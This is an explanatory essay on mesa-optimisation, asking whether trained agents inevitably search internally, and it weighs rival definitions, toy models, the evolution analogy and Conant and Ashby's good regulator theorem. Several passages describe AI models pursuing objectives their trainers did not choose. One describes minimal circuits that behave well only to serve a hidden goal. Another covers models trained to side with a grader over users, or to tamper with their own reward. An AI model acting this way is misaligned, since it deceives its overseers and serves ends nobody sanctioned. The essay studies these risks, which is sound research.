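# Do capable agents inevitably optimise internally, and what does human evolution tell us about AI?

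## What internal optimisation means and how the argument for it runs

Internal optimisation is any process inside a system that improves an output against some objective. Its clearest form is internal search, in which a system generates or compares candidate actions or plans and picks those that score well. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend, worry about internal optimisation because training shapes the inner workings of modern AI systems, and it might produce a system that searches for ways to meet an objective nobody chose. Many of these researchers cite evolution as a precedent, because it is a blind search over genomes that produced human beings, who plan. People disagree about whether AI training must repeat this, tends to, or merely could.

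Many things dependably bring about a result, but only some seem to weigh one course of action against another. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, a thermostat turns on the boiler when the room gets cold, and a plant grows upwards and sprouts again when someone cuts it back, all apparently without weighing alternatives. A chess program with tree search does seem to weigh them. It runs through its possible moves, the replies to them and the replies to those, scores the resulting positions, and plays the move that leads to the best one. A person planning a trip to the shops also seems to weigh alternatives, finding a free hour and then choosing whichever shop will be nearest at that time.

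An AI agent's policy is the rule by which it turns what it observes into actions. The rule is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Programmers choose a measure of error, and an algorithm called gradient descent repeatedly calculates how the error changes with each parameter and shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. Flint's *The ground of optimization* gives an example with a single parameter, x, which is adjusted to find the square root of two. The error is (x² − 2)², and the first estimate is x = 1, where the slope is −4. With a step size of 0.001 the next estimate is 1.004, and after many more steps the estimate settles near 1.414. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts and receives a numerical reward for the results, and the algorithm adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward.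 Neither procedure determines how the finished policy works inside, because a network that has stored good responses can earn the same score as one that works them out afresh.

### The 2019 definition

The standard vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Whether a system is an optimiser therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, and good results alone do not establish that it is one. They give the example of a bottle cap, whose designer searched through possible tools for one that would hold water in. The cap is a product of optimisation but runs no search itself, and the same is true of most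 image classifiers.

When training produces a network that searches, there are two optimisers. The base optimiser is the outer process, such as gradient descent, that shapes the network. The network is the mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below", chosen as the opposite of "meta". Each has its own objective. Programmers specify the base objective, but the mesa-objective, which the network uses to choose among options, is whatever the base optimiser happened to find that did well in training. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward there, but they lead to different behaviour once the agent meets a blue door and a red object that is not a door. Hubinger and colleagues call the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective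 the inner alignment problem.

The idea is older than the name "mesa-optimization". *Mesa-Optimization*, by Rice, Bensinger and Bloom, traces a similar idea to an online discussion in 2003, and the usual term before 2019 was "optimization daemons". Arbital's *Optimization daemons* explains that term with the example of natural selection, which put so much pressure on DNA that the DNA came to specify brains with aims of their own. Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace the term because it came out of discussions of humans and evolution and carried anthropomorphic connotations. So the comparison with evolution helped give rise to the concept, rather than being added later to illustrate it.

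In an interview with the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger gave two reasons for defining optimisation by a network's internal structure, even though that structure is hard to see. First, two networks may behave identically throughout training, one by searching and the other by following heuristics (rules that map a situation fairly directly to an action), and then behave quite differently once circumstances change. Second, training methods favour some internal structures over others, for instance simpler ones, so nobody can estimate how often training produces optimisers without saying what an optimiser looks like inside. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that gradient descent selects mostly on behaviour, and that so little was known about the insides of networks that behaviour might be easier to predict. The objection has force, and Hubinger and colleagues themselves concede that "optimizer"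 has no general and precise definition and that it would be hard to tell whether a given network is one.

### Rival definitions

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, argues that "optimisation" covers both selection and control. A selection process can try any option in a space, gets feedback on how good each one is, and is judged only on its final choice. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path and must steer as it goes, so every step counts. The 2019 definition includes selection and excludes control, which Demski thinks is not obviously right. A guided missile might have a world model, an internal representation that lets it predict the effects of its actions, and might use a formula to compute its course towards a represented target. It would still not meet the 2019 definition, because it compares no alternatives. The chess program does both selection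 and control, since it gets only one chance at each move in the game but chooses the move well by running a selection process internally. Demski writes that this is the best known way to build a very powerful controller, but he suspects that systems can become "agent-like" without it, and that a controller that does no search could still be badly misaligned.

Flint defines optimisation by behaviour, without separating the optimiser from the thing being optimised. He calls a physical system an optimising system if it tends towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, and keeps doing so when disturbed. A tree qualifies because it grows a new trunk after someone cuts it down. The bottle cap does not, because water that has escaped shows no tendency to return. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also qualifies, though weakly, so the definition covers far more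 than the systems that worry alignment researchers.

Philosophers had met the same difficulty with beliefs and desires. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes a way of predicting behaviour that he calls the intentional stance. One treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. He holds that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense. The strategy works on a chess computer, which will not take a knight if doing so loses a rook. It works a little on apple trees, some varieties of which are more "cautious" than others about concluding that spring has come. He calls the thermostat about as degenerate a case as could hold anyone's attention. He uses a lectern to show why the strategy does not make everything a believer. One could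 describe the lectern as wanting to stay exactly where it is, and this would predict its behaviour perfectly, but it would add nothing to what everyone already knew. The same is true of the bottle cap.

Dennett argues that as a system's senses and behaviour grow richer, its internal states must track its surroundings more closely, so a test of behaviour also constrains what the internal machinery can be like. This is an argument for internal representation, but a system can represent the world without comparing plans for changing it. Goals are also hard to infer from behaviour. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an observer would need full observability, an agent that maximises its utility optimally and generalises perfectly, and freedom to design the test environments. Agents built on language models are unlikely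 to meet those conditions. Looking inside does not remove the difficulty, according to *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), because attempts to find goals in a model's internal states depend on how one interprets those states.

*What's General-Purpose Search* (Wentworth, 2022) uses a broader notion of search. A general-purpose search process takes in a problem or goal from a fairly wide class and returns a plan that solves it. Wentworth was answering people who pictured search as "babble and prune", proposing whole plans and discarding the bad ones, and who concluded that training would never favour anything so wasteful. People planning a shopping trip, by contrast, mostly start from the tightest constraint, usually time, which rules out most plans, and fill in the details later. Route-finding programs also break the problem into parts, for example by first finding a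 way to Sacramento when planning a route from Los Angeles to Seattle. For Wentworth, the important feature is that the same process can be given a different goal. He expects training to favour such a process, chiefly because it is compact.

The broader the notion becomes, the harder it is to say what it excludes. *Searching for Search*, written at the AI company Conjecture, starts from disagreement about what counts as search. People agree that tree search does, but disagree about natural selection and gradient descent, which is awkward for an argument that treats both as outer searches. An image classifier narrows an enormous range of possible pictures down to one label, layer by layer, but hardly anyone means that by dangerous optimisation. Strong chess players see groups of pieces as single units and look for threats. If a network did the same, a researcher looking for lists of candidate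 moves could miss its search over threats.

The five examples fare differently under each definition. Some of these verdicts extend a definition to a case its author did not treat.

| | Hubinger and colleagues: internal search | Demski: selection or control | Flint: optimising system | Dennett: intentional stance | Wentworth: general-purpose search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | Neither | No | No, the stance adds nothing | No |
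| Thermostat | No | Control | Yes, together with its room | Barely | No |
| Plant | No | Control | Yes | To a small degree | No |
| Chess program with tree search | Yes | Control, with selection inside | Yes, against opponents it can beat | Yes | Only in part: many positions, one kind of goal |
| Person planning a trip | Yes, by the authors' account of humans | Control, with selection inside if the person compares plans | Yes | Yes | Yes |

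The definitions differ most over plants and thermostats, which are the cases that bear on AI. Suppose a machine ran a factory very well by continual correction, like a very elaborate living plant. It would be optimising under Flint's definition but not under the 2019 one, even if everyone agreed on the facts about it.

### The argument and its three strengths

Set out in steps, the argument from evolution to AI runs as follows.

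1. An agent that copes well with situations unlike any it has met must search at run time, because no stock of ready-made responses could cover them.
2. Evolution, an outer search over genomes, produced beings that search in this way.
3. AI training is an outer search of the same kind, over the parameters of a network.
4. So a sufficiently capable trained AI will search internally.

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a physics teaching text, gives a mild version of the argument. A model that must do well on a wide variety of inputs can gain by planning its answers instead of memorising one for each situation, and human beings are the famous example of an optimised system with objectives of its own. The fear that a model's own objectives will be the wrong ones requires a further step, because a mesa-optimiser might pursue exactly what its trainers specified.

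If premise 1 is true without exception, the conclusion follows from it alone, and the evidence from evolution is not needed, because any capable agent searches, whatever made it. If premise 1 is false, premises 2 and 3 show only that an outer search can produce an inner one, since this has happened at least once. Evolution could also support the claim that training tends to produce agents that search internally, but only if training resembles evolution in whatever respects led evolution to produce brains that plan.

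The strength of Premise 1 also depends on the definition. Under the intentional stance it is nearly a truism, because coping flexibly with new situations is much of what makes a system worth treating as a rational agent. Under the 2019 definition it is a strong claim about mechanism, and Demski's controllers are the obvious candidates for counterexamples. An argument that establishes the first claim cannot then assume the second. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are explicit about their definition, which does not require a search. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI "wants" something if it reliably steers towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting to change.

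The conclusion also comes in three strengths, and writers often don't say which they mean. The weakest is that training can produce internal search, which one clear case would prove. Arbital goes no further than this, claiming that enough optimisation pressure "can" turn a system into an optimiser.

The middle claim is that training favours internal search. Hubinger said on AXRP that we should expect trained models to search because search is relatively simple and generalises well. *Institutional AI* (2026) calls mesa-optimisation "likely" in capable systems, and Yudkowsky and Soares write that building sufficiently impressive AIs "will tend to" make them want things, using "want" in a behavioural sense. A single case cannot settle this claim. It needs either a theory of what training selects for or a count of what training has produced. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues offered theory, since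 they expected mesa-optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than any that existed then.

The strongest claim is that every capable agent must search internally, which a single capable agent without internal search would refute. Few writers assert this outright. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025) calls the emergence of mesa-optimisers "inevitable", but uses the term for subagents that form within a larger mind. Hubinger and colleagues expressly reject that usage and apply the term to the whole network. They come close to claiming that internal search is necessary only for particular tasks. They note that simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, but that a network that learned to play chess well within reasonable limits on computation would plausibly have to perform something like a tree search internally.

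The 2019 paper is more cautious about evolution than many who have repeated it. Rice and colleagues state flatly that humans are mesa-optimisers of natural selection. The 2019 paper has nearly the same sentence, but adds in a footnote that the real situation is more complicated and that its authors do not expect the analogy "to live up to intense scrutiny". They offer it as "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)". An existence proof supports the weakest of the three claims, and this one holds only if human brains search in the paper's sense, which is a question for psychology and neuroscience.

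## Theoretical arguments about when training favours internal search

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues gave two reasons why gradient descent might favour internal search. The first is that an agent has to cope with a variety of situations, and the second is that a search procedure can be a short description of a complicated policy. Later critics have mostly accepted their claims about tasks but disputed their assumptions about training.

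### The diversity argument

Hubinger and colleagues begin by measuring the work of finding a good policy in bits of optimisation power. An optimiser applies one bit each time it rules out half of the remaining policies. If one policy in a thousand is good enough, finding it takes about ten bits, because halving a thousand ten times leaves about one. If only one in a million is good enough, it takes about twenty. Each standard of performance therefore requires a minimum number of bits.

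Training can apply those bits in advance, by selecting a finely tuned policy. The trained network can also apply some of them at run time, by selecting a finely tuned action for its current situation. In 2019, developers spent far more computing power on training most networks than on running them. Hubinger and colleagues thought that this generally favoured optimising during training, which would produce a network of well-tuned heuristics. But optimising at run time has the advantage that it only has to find a good action for the present situation, whereas training must produce heuristics that work in every situation the network might meet.

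Their toy model turns this into a calculation with four quantities:

- N is the number of different situations, each of which requires a completely distinct policy.
- P is the optimisation power, in bits, that training applies in total. It is roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- x is the optimisation power that the trained network applies at run time in each situation.
- f(x) is the optimisation power that training must spend to build a network capable of x bits of search.

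After building the search, training has P − f(x) bits left for tuning the network's responses. It must divide them among N situations, so each situation gets (P − f(x))/N. The search itself is available in full in every situation, so it adds x to each. Hubinger and colleagues assume that training settles on whatever x makes the sum largest:

x* = argmax over x of [(P − f(x))/N + x], where f(x) ≤ P

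"Argmax over x" means the value of x that makes the expression in brackets largest, and x* denotes that value. The constraint f(x) ≤ P means that building the search cannot use more than the P bits available from training. As a rule of thumb, more search is worth building as long as the next bit of it takes fewer than N bits of training, because N bits of training add only one bit to each situation.

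The 2019 paper leaves f unspecified, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose that P is 1,000 and f(x) = x², so that each further bit of search uses more of P than the last. The sum, x + (1,000 − x²)/N, then has slope 1 − 2x/N and peaks at x = N/2. With 20 situations, the best x is 10. The search uses 100 bits and the other 900 give each situation 45, so the total is 55, against 50 without search. With 100 situations, the same rule gives x = 50, but a search that strong would need 2,500 bits. The largest x possible with 1,000 bits is the square root of 1,000, about 31.6. Each situation then gets 31.6 bits, against 10 without search.

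In this version a little search always helps, because the first small amount uses almost no bits. That is hard to believe of a real network, which would need to represent options, predict their results and score them before it could search at all. If any search instead uses a fixed 600 bits on top of x², then with 20 situations a search of 10 bits leaves only 300 bits for tuning, or 15 per situation. The total of 25 is half of what training could achieve without search. With 100 situations, the 400 bits left after the fixed 600 allow a search of 20 bits, which is still better than the 10 that training could achieve without search.

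| Situations (N) | Fixed cost of building any search | Best x, if training builds a search | Total per situation with search | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | 10 | 55 | 50 |
| 100 | None | 31.6 | 31.6 | 10 |
| 20 | 600 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 100 | 600 | 20 | 20 | 10 |

When the fixed number of bits needed to build a search is included, search breaks even at 50 situations. Making the training budget ten times larger lowers that threshold only to about 49, because a larger budget also allows more tuning. In this example, once training has enough bits to build a search, whether it favours search depends mainly on how varied the task is. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers who wanted to avoid mesa-optimisers might train many narrow systems instead of one general one. They also apply the model to evolution, which had to spread its optimisation power over so many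 circumstances that plants, which do no optimising of their own, got very simple policies, while animals with nervous systems could manage more complex ones.

The argument depends most on the assumption that each situation needs a completely distinct policy. Hubinger and colleagues admit that N is somewhat vague, since one can divide an environment into situations at several levels. Real situations also overlap. If 100 situations fall into 20 groups, and one policy serves every situation in a group, then the N that matters is 20, and the fixed overhead of search outweighs its benefit. Arithmetic is an extreme case. Adding with carries works for all 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and it involves no comparison of candidate answers. Variety in the inputs is therefore a poor guide to N, which depends on how much variety remains after the network has learned whatever the situations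 have in common.

The model also assumes that tuned responses carry over to no other situation, while the search carries over to all of them, because f(x) does not depend on N. Hubinger and colleagues justify this by saying that optimisation is a general algorithm that looks much the same wherever it is applied, though they grant that f(x) is not completely independent of N. But a search has to predict what each option would lead to. If the situations had nothing in common, the network would have to learn a separate way of predicting for each one, and f(x) would grow with N. The argument therefore fits tasks in which one world model works in every situation but no modest set of heuristics does. Chess is a good candidate, since the rules are the same in every position but the best move can depend on where a single pawn stands.

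Thane Ruthenis sharpened the diversity argument in a comment on Wentworth's essay about general-purpose search. Agents in the real world often face problems unlike any they have met, so they cannot have memorised even a nearly correct response. If failure is fatal, this puts direct pressure on them to be able to solve new problems, in addition to any preference for simplicity. Wentworth agreed that his essay had missed this. Ruthenis added that machine learning already applies some of the same pressure, because developers avoid repeating training examples. The pressure is probably weaker than in nature, though, because a network that fails on a strange example receives only a small correction and can still do well on average by handling the common cases. A new example can also differ from earlier ones only in its details, as most new sums do.

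### The compression argument

The compression argument can work without variety in the training tasks. Hubinger and colleagues observe that training methods generally favour simpler networks among those that perform equally well, and that a search procedure can replace a very complex policy because training then has to encode only how to find the policy. Their example is a network that receives a maze and must output a path through it. Writing down a path with a million left-or-right turns takes a million bits. A program that finds a way through any maze might take a few thousand bits, however large the maze is. If training strongly favoured short programs, it might produce a network that could solve every maze, even if the network had trained on only one.

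The preference for simplicity has several possible sources. A network of limited size cannot store everything, so training has to use the available parameters efficiently. Programmers often penalise large parameters or make different parts of a network share parameters. Neural networks also tend to fit simple functions to their data even without a penalty. Hubinger and colleagues mention cases where compression cannot lead to search. A table that stores a separate answer for every input will never be a mesa-optimiser, and a network that learns to classify random noise gains little from compression because noise has no structure.

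Even where compression helps, search is only one way to achieve it. The rules for adding with carries are short and cover every sum, but involve no search. A preference for short descriptions leads to search only when the task has no comparably short direct method. Solving mazes may well be such a task, but it is much less clear that conversation or driving is.

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov (2022) objected to the compression argument's assumption about training. The argument depends on one of several meanings of "simple", namely low Kolmogorov complexity. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that does a job, regardless of how long that program takes to run. Vendrov's extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order. It is probably the shortest sorting method to describe, but it would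 take about 8 × 10⁶⁷ shuffles on average to sort a pack of 52 cards. Human programmers care about short programs because their own time usually costs more than the computer's, and Vendrov thinks this is why explicit search looks like the natural solution to them.

Gradient descent works under a different constraint. Before training begins, a network's designers fix how much computation it can do, and gradient descent then looks for the parameters that perform best within that limit. Vendrov imagined a network limited to 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Any computation the network uses to compare options is unavailable for computing a better answer directly. So a search has to improve performance enough to justify the computation it uses. Its short description helps only if gradient descent strongly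 favours shortness, which Vendrov doubted. He thought the result might well be "a diffuse bundle of heuristics".

Chess shows how quickly a search can grow. A typical position allows about thirty moves, so looking three moves ahead (one's own, the reply and one's next) leads to about 27,000 positions. If a network with Vendrov's budget held them all in memory at once, each would get less than four bytes, which is too little to record where the pieces stand. Today's large networks have far more room, but every further move multiplies the number of positions by about thirty.

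Vendrov limited his conclusion to search in the sense of evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best. Gradient descent might still produce control, even elaborate control with several levels, and it might produce networks that represent the outcome they steer towards. He also allowed that training might produce search in domains with few regularities for heuristics to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes. He thought that evolution, unlike gradient descent, favours short descriptions, because of the genomic bottleneck.

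Wentworth argued that gradient descent favours compact policies. If a policy needs only a few of a network's parameters, the others can take almost any value without disrupting it. Many parameter settings then implement the same policy, so training is more likely to find one of them. Vendrov replied that, if this were right, developers should be able to shrink a language model such as GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its size, but in practice performance dropped dramatically after about a twofold reduction. He preferred the explanation that networks generalise because training penalises the sum of the squares of their parameters, and a small sum of squares is not the same as a short description.

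Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, thought the two might be nearly equivalent. He argued that if half of the directions in a network's parameter space make no difference to its performance, that is already a great deal of freedom, so a twofold reduction does not count against Wentworth's argument. His calculations suggested that this freedom depends on how many independent features a network computes and how large they are, which looks like some measure of complexity, though perhaps not program length. Vendrov said his own view depended on the answer to the question.

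More recent theory shows a preference for simplicity in reinforcement learning, but not necessarily for short programs. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) measures a policy's complexity with the local learning coefficient, which is based on the shape of the regret function around the policy. Regret is how far a policy's reward falls short of the best achievable. The theory predicts that training moves from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret. In a gridworld, a small simulated world made of squares, regret fell in sudden drops while the coefficient rose, as predicted. Training seems to start with simple policies and replace them when a more complex one earns enough extra reward. This supports the compression argument only if search procedures also count as simple by this measure, which is a separate question.

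### Why search might earn its cost

Wentworth's other reply to Vendrov was that good search takes much less computation than people suppose. His main example is problem relaxation, in which one drops some of a problem's constraints, solves the easier problem, and uses its solution as a guide to the original one. If a maze had no walls, the shortest route to the exit would be a straight line. The length of that line is a useful heuristic for the real maze, because it is usually better to explore first in the directions that bring the exit closer. The same method produces heuristics for many other problems, so a network that had learned it would not need to learn new heuristics for every task.

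Wentworth also argued that heuristics tend to depend on the environment more than on the goal. Straight-line distance is a fair guide for most road trips, whatever the destination, and someone who is always short of time does well to look for a free slot first, whether planning a workout or a holiday. Heuristics that a network learns for one goal would therefore reduce the computation its search needs for another, as would storing the solutions to recurring subproblems.

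His last argument concerns recursion. A route-finder can plan each stage of a long journey by running the same procedure with a new start and destination, but only if the procedure is "retargetable", Wentworth's term for a search that can take on any goal from a wide range. A procedure with one goal built in would need separate machinery for the stages. Training that favours compactness should therefore favour retargetable search. If so, this matters for safety, because such a search could serve a goal that its trainers never considered. Wentworth also thought that people might be able to find where the network represents its goal and insert a better one.

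Vendrov agreed that the existence of general methods for generating heuristics was a strong reason to expect training to produce something like A*, a standard route-finding algorithm that uses a heuristic to decide which partial routes to extend. He wrote that Wentworth's essay had moved him substantially towards expecting such algorithms inside networks, despite the computation they require. He thought the argument from recursion was even stronger, but only for recurrent networks, which can run the same parameters repeatedly. It did not apply to the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, which runs through its layers once for each output. He still thought the compression argument in the 2019 paper was wrong, at least for the training methods of the time.

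Vendrov and Wentworth's remaining disagreement was partly about what counts as search. Vendrov thought that people solving a problem might evaluate only a few dozen possibilities directly and otherwise rely on abstractions and analogies, which he called "not very search-like". Wentworth considered this a prime example of search, because it takes a goal and produces a plan. Another commenter, Oliver Sourbut, pointed out that Wentworth's definition also seemed to cover matrix inversion, which calculates the best-fitting line through a set of points without considering any alternatives. Sourbut preferred to reserve the word for processes that make proposals and weigh them, even if the first proposal is so good that they never need a second. On this stricter definition, Wentworth's arguments support internal search only where the efficient procedure still compares options at some stage, as A*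 does. Training that kept improving a network's heuristics could eventually make them so good that the network went straight to the answer without comparing options.

Hubinger and colleagues suggested that training might produce search even when search is not the best way to do the task. People often act as optimisers, so a network may need to represent optimisation to predict them, and it might reuse that machinery to make its own choices. Hubinger and colleagues noted that this could happen without anyone asking a system to model people, as long as people produced its training data. Language models fit this description because they first learn by predicting human writing. But a network might also predict the outcome of someone's deliberation from familiar patterns, as one can guess a friend's order at a restaurant without working through the menu. It is unclear from this suggestion why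 training should favour simulating the deliberation, which is more laborious.

### Whether gradient descent can get there

The toy model assumes that training finds the best value of x. Gradient descent may not find it, because it improves a network in small steps from its current state. Hubinger and colleagues call the difficulty of arriving at a given algorithm in this way its reachability. A search procedure is reachable only if there is a path to it along which performance improves at nearly every step. Hubinger and colleagues worried that optimisation algorithms are so complex that a large part of one might have to be in place before it improved performance.

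In the worked example with 100 situations, a complete search is well worth the fixed 600 bits it needs. But a training process that has put 500 bits into building the search has gained nothing so far, and it could have used those bits to give each situation five more bits of tuning. A process that followed only immediate improvements would always do the tuning and never build the search.

The fixed overhead of search is a less serious obstacle if the parts of a search are useful separately, and some of them probably are. A network that can predict the effects of an action can use the prediction to choose a better response, even if it considers only one action. Comparing two options is better than considering one, and looking one move ahead is better than not looking ahead. If each addition improves performance enough to outweigh its own overhead, gradient descent can build the search one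 part at a time.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that memory also favours internal search, because a network that can save intermediate results and return to them later has more time for its computations and so is less affected by the implicit penalty on slow algorithms. A recurrent network can do this by passing information from each time step to the next, and a language model can do it by writing out its reasoning as text. Training favours internal search less when programmers attach a hand-written tree search to the network, because developing its own search would then benefit its performance less.

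A single forward pass of a transformer offers much less room for internal search. Each layer has its own parameters, and information goes through the layers once, in order, so the network cannot reuse one operation in a loop as a program can. If it needs the same operation at ten successive stages, it has to learn it separately in ten layers. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an essay from a training programme for alignment researchers, concludes that transformers very likely cannot run a search of variable length, such as a tree search, within one pass. If a network of n layers could do only n steps of a tree search, it would probably play a game better by using heuristics.

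The number of layers limits how many steps can follow one another, but not how many options a network can consider at the same stage. A wide network could score many candidate moves in one layer and pick the best in the next few, but it could not run more steps when a problem turned out to be hard. In the toy model, this limit on steps is a cap on x, which Hubinger and colleagues mention only in a footnote. The cap can reverse the result. With 100 situations, the fixed term of 600 and at most 5 bits of search at run time, the total is 8.75 bits per situation, less than the 10 that training achieves without search.

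*Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicts that training will produce a messy stack of heuristics that borrows elements of search. The essay compares this to a chess grandmaster with one second to choose a move, who probably doesn't work through a tree of variations but relies on heuristics shaped by years of doing so. If networks are like this, the amount of search in them should grow gradually as they become more powerful, with no single moment at which a network becomes an optimiser.

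The essay also makes predictions that experiments could refute. One concerns the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a bag's weight limit. A standard method builds a table of the best achievable value for each smaller limit, using earlier entries to calculate later ones. The essay predicts that a network trained on small knapsack problems will not rediscover this method. It also predicts that a general-purpose language model will use different internal machinery for chess and Go, although one tree-search algorithm could handle both. A commenter disagreed about the knapsack problem and expected a network with enough layers to build the table. The commenter also thought that repeating a general search procedure in every layer could be worthwhile for a network computing many things at once, if the procedure helped with enough different tasks.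 An author replied that finding the table method inside a network would change their view of mesa-optimisation "quite a bit".

### Minimal circuits

In their 2019 paper, Hubinger and colleagues took further the idea that a limit on computing discourages search. They reasoned that if a penalty on a program's length favours mesa-optimisers, a penalty on its running time should discourage them, because training would do better to work out useful heuristics in advance. This led them to a speculative conjecture about Boolean circuits, which are fixed arrangements of simple logic gates. They conjectured that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem is ever a mesa-optimiser. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. The intuition is that a minimal circuit has no spare gates, and gates that evaluate rejected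 options seem wasteful.

The conjecture is hard to defend as a general claim because some problems consist of choosing between options. Suppose a circuit receives the payoffs of eight possible actions and must output the action with the highest payoff. Changing any one payoff can change the right answer, so every circuit that solves the problem, including the smallest, must use all eight. It is natural to describe such a circuit as comparing candidate actions. A defender of the conjecture could reply that the circuit is given the options and their scores, so it hardly has an objective of its own. That reply would save the conjecture by narrowing the definition of a mesa-optimiser.

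Hubinger's essay *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* gives a more worrying kind of counterexample. As Vendrov summarises it, if search solves some task with the least computation, one can construct a task for which the minimal circuit is deceptive, meaning that it behaves as its trainers intend only in order to serve a different goal. Vendrov denies that search takes the least computation for the tasks and networks in use. He also thought that Hubinger meant something broader by "search" than he did. Hubinger wanted to know whether a penalty on computation could rule out deception in every case, whereas Vendrov wanted to know what training does by default. In any case, gradient descent does not look for minimal circuits, because the designers have already fixed the size and depth of the network, so the conjecture has little direct bearing on the networks people train, whether or not it is true.

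### Which habits reinforcement learning spreads

Another theoretical approach is to predict which of a model's existing habits training will make more common. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for this called Trait Selection Decomposition. It is meant to measure the pressures that make a trait spread during reinforcement learning, which people have mostly argued about in qualitative terms. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

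The fixed amount of computing connects this prediction to the diversity argument. When developers add environments without adding computing, each environment gets a smaller share of the training. A habit that helps in only one environment then gets less practice, while a habit that helps in all of them gets as much as before. The 2019 toy model divides the tuning budget by N for the same reason.

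*Physics of RL* uses a separate, simpler toy model to show how a habit of reasoning about reward could take over. In each attempt at a task, the model either reasons about reward or takes a direct approach. Training makes an approach more frequent when it earns more reward, and the model improves faster at whichever approach it uses more. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts with an advantage in skill and the direct approach does not improve too fast, or if reward-seeking improves quickly enough to catch up. With many environments, practice in one also helps in the others. If skill at reward-seeking carries over well, each added environment makes that skill grow faster, and even a very rare habit can become dominant. A habit that starts out rarer needs more environments to do so.

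The essay describes several of its assumptions as strong and unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at a task directly does nothing to improve the reward-seeking approach to it. It adds that the same reasoning could apply to any other pattern of thinking that helps across enough of the training. Internal search could be such a pattern. If a model sometimes compared plans before acting, and if practising this in one environment improved its plans in others, varied training should make it compare plans more often. This would fix a weakness in the 2019 model, because training would only need to reinforce an existing habit that already improved performance, rather than find the best division of labour in one step.

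The theory only partly supports the diversity argument. It gives a reason why variety should favour general strategies over local ones, but it does not show that the general strategy will be a search. One commenter on *Physics of RL* remarked that arithmetic probably generalises well across environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Arithmetic does not require comparing plans either. Another commenter distinguished treating the reward process as something to influence from planning with foresight, which the essay had conflated. A policy could tamper slightly with its own reward by accident, receive more reward as a result, and through repetition come to do so reliably without ever planning to. So even firm evidence that varied training produces reward-seekers would not be evidence that it produces planners.

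The evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, argues that tracking the grader's preferences is a reliable way to earn reward under almost any reward function. The researchers took four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run without safety training, and taught each that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. Both experiments compared models with more and less training. A direct test of the diversity argument would instead hold the amount of training fixed, vary the number of environments,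 and check whether the models chose actions by comparing alternatives.

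## Theorems about what a capable agent must contain

The diversity and compression arguments concern what training tends to produce. A theorem that every competent agent has a certain internal structure could settle more, because it would hold however the agent came about. *Agent structure problem*, by Dovetail, a group that studies the mathematics of agents, describes the theorem that the argument from evolution would need. The group conjectures that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure, but it calls the conjecture "pre-formal", so there is not yet a precise statement to prove. *Robust finite policies are nontrivially structured* takes a small step towards one. It treats policies as finite automata, machines that move between a fixed set of internal states, and proves that policies meeting certain standards of robustness share a structural feature. The better-known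 theorems instead concern how much an agent's behaviour must reveal about its environment.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970) proved the good regulator theorem in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They considered a regulator that acts on a system to keep outcomes steady, as a control tower does at an airport. The system takes each of its possible states with a fixed probability, the regulator responds with an action, and the state and action together determine the outcome. Regulation is successful, in their sense, when the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, meaning they vary as little as possible. The theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator follows a fixed rule that assigns one action to each state of the system. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because this rule maps the system's states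 to the regulator's actions.

To prove this, suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes took one action and sometimes another, and that these led to different outcomes. Shifting some probability to the action whose outcome was more common overall would make the outcomes less varied, so the regulator would not be optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it loses nothing by always choosing the same action.

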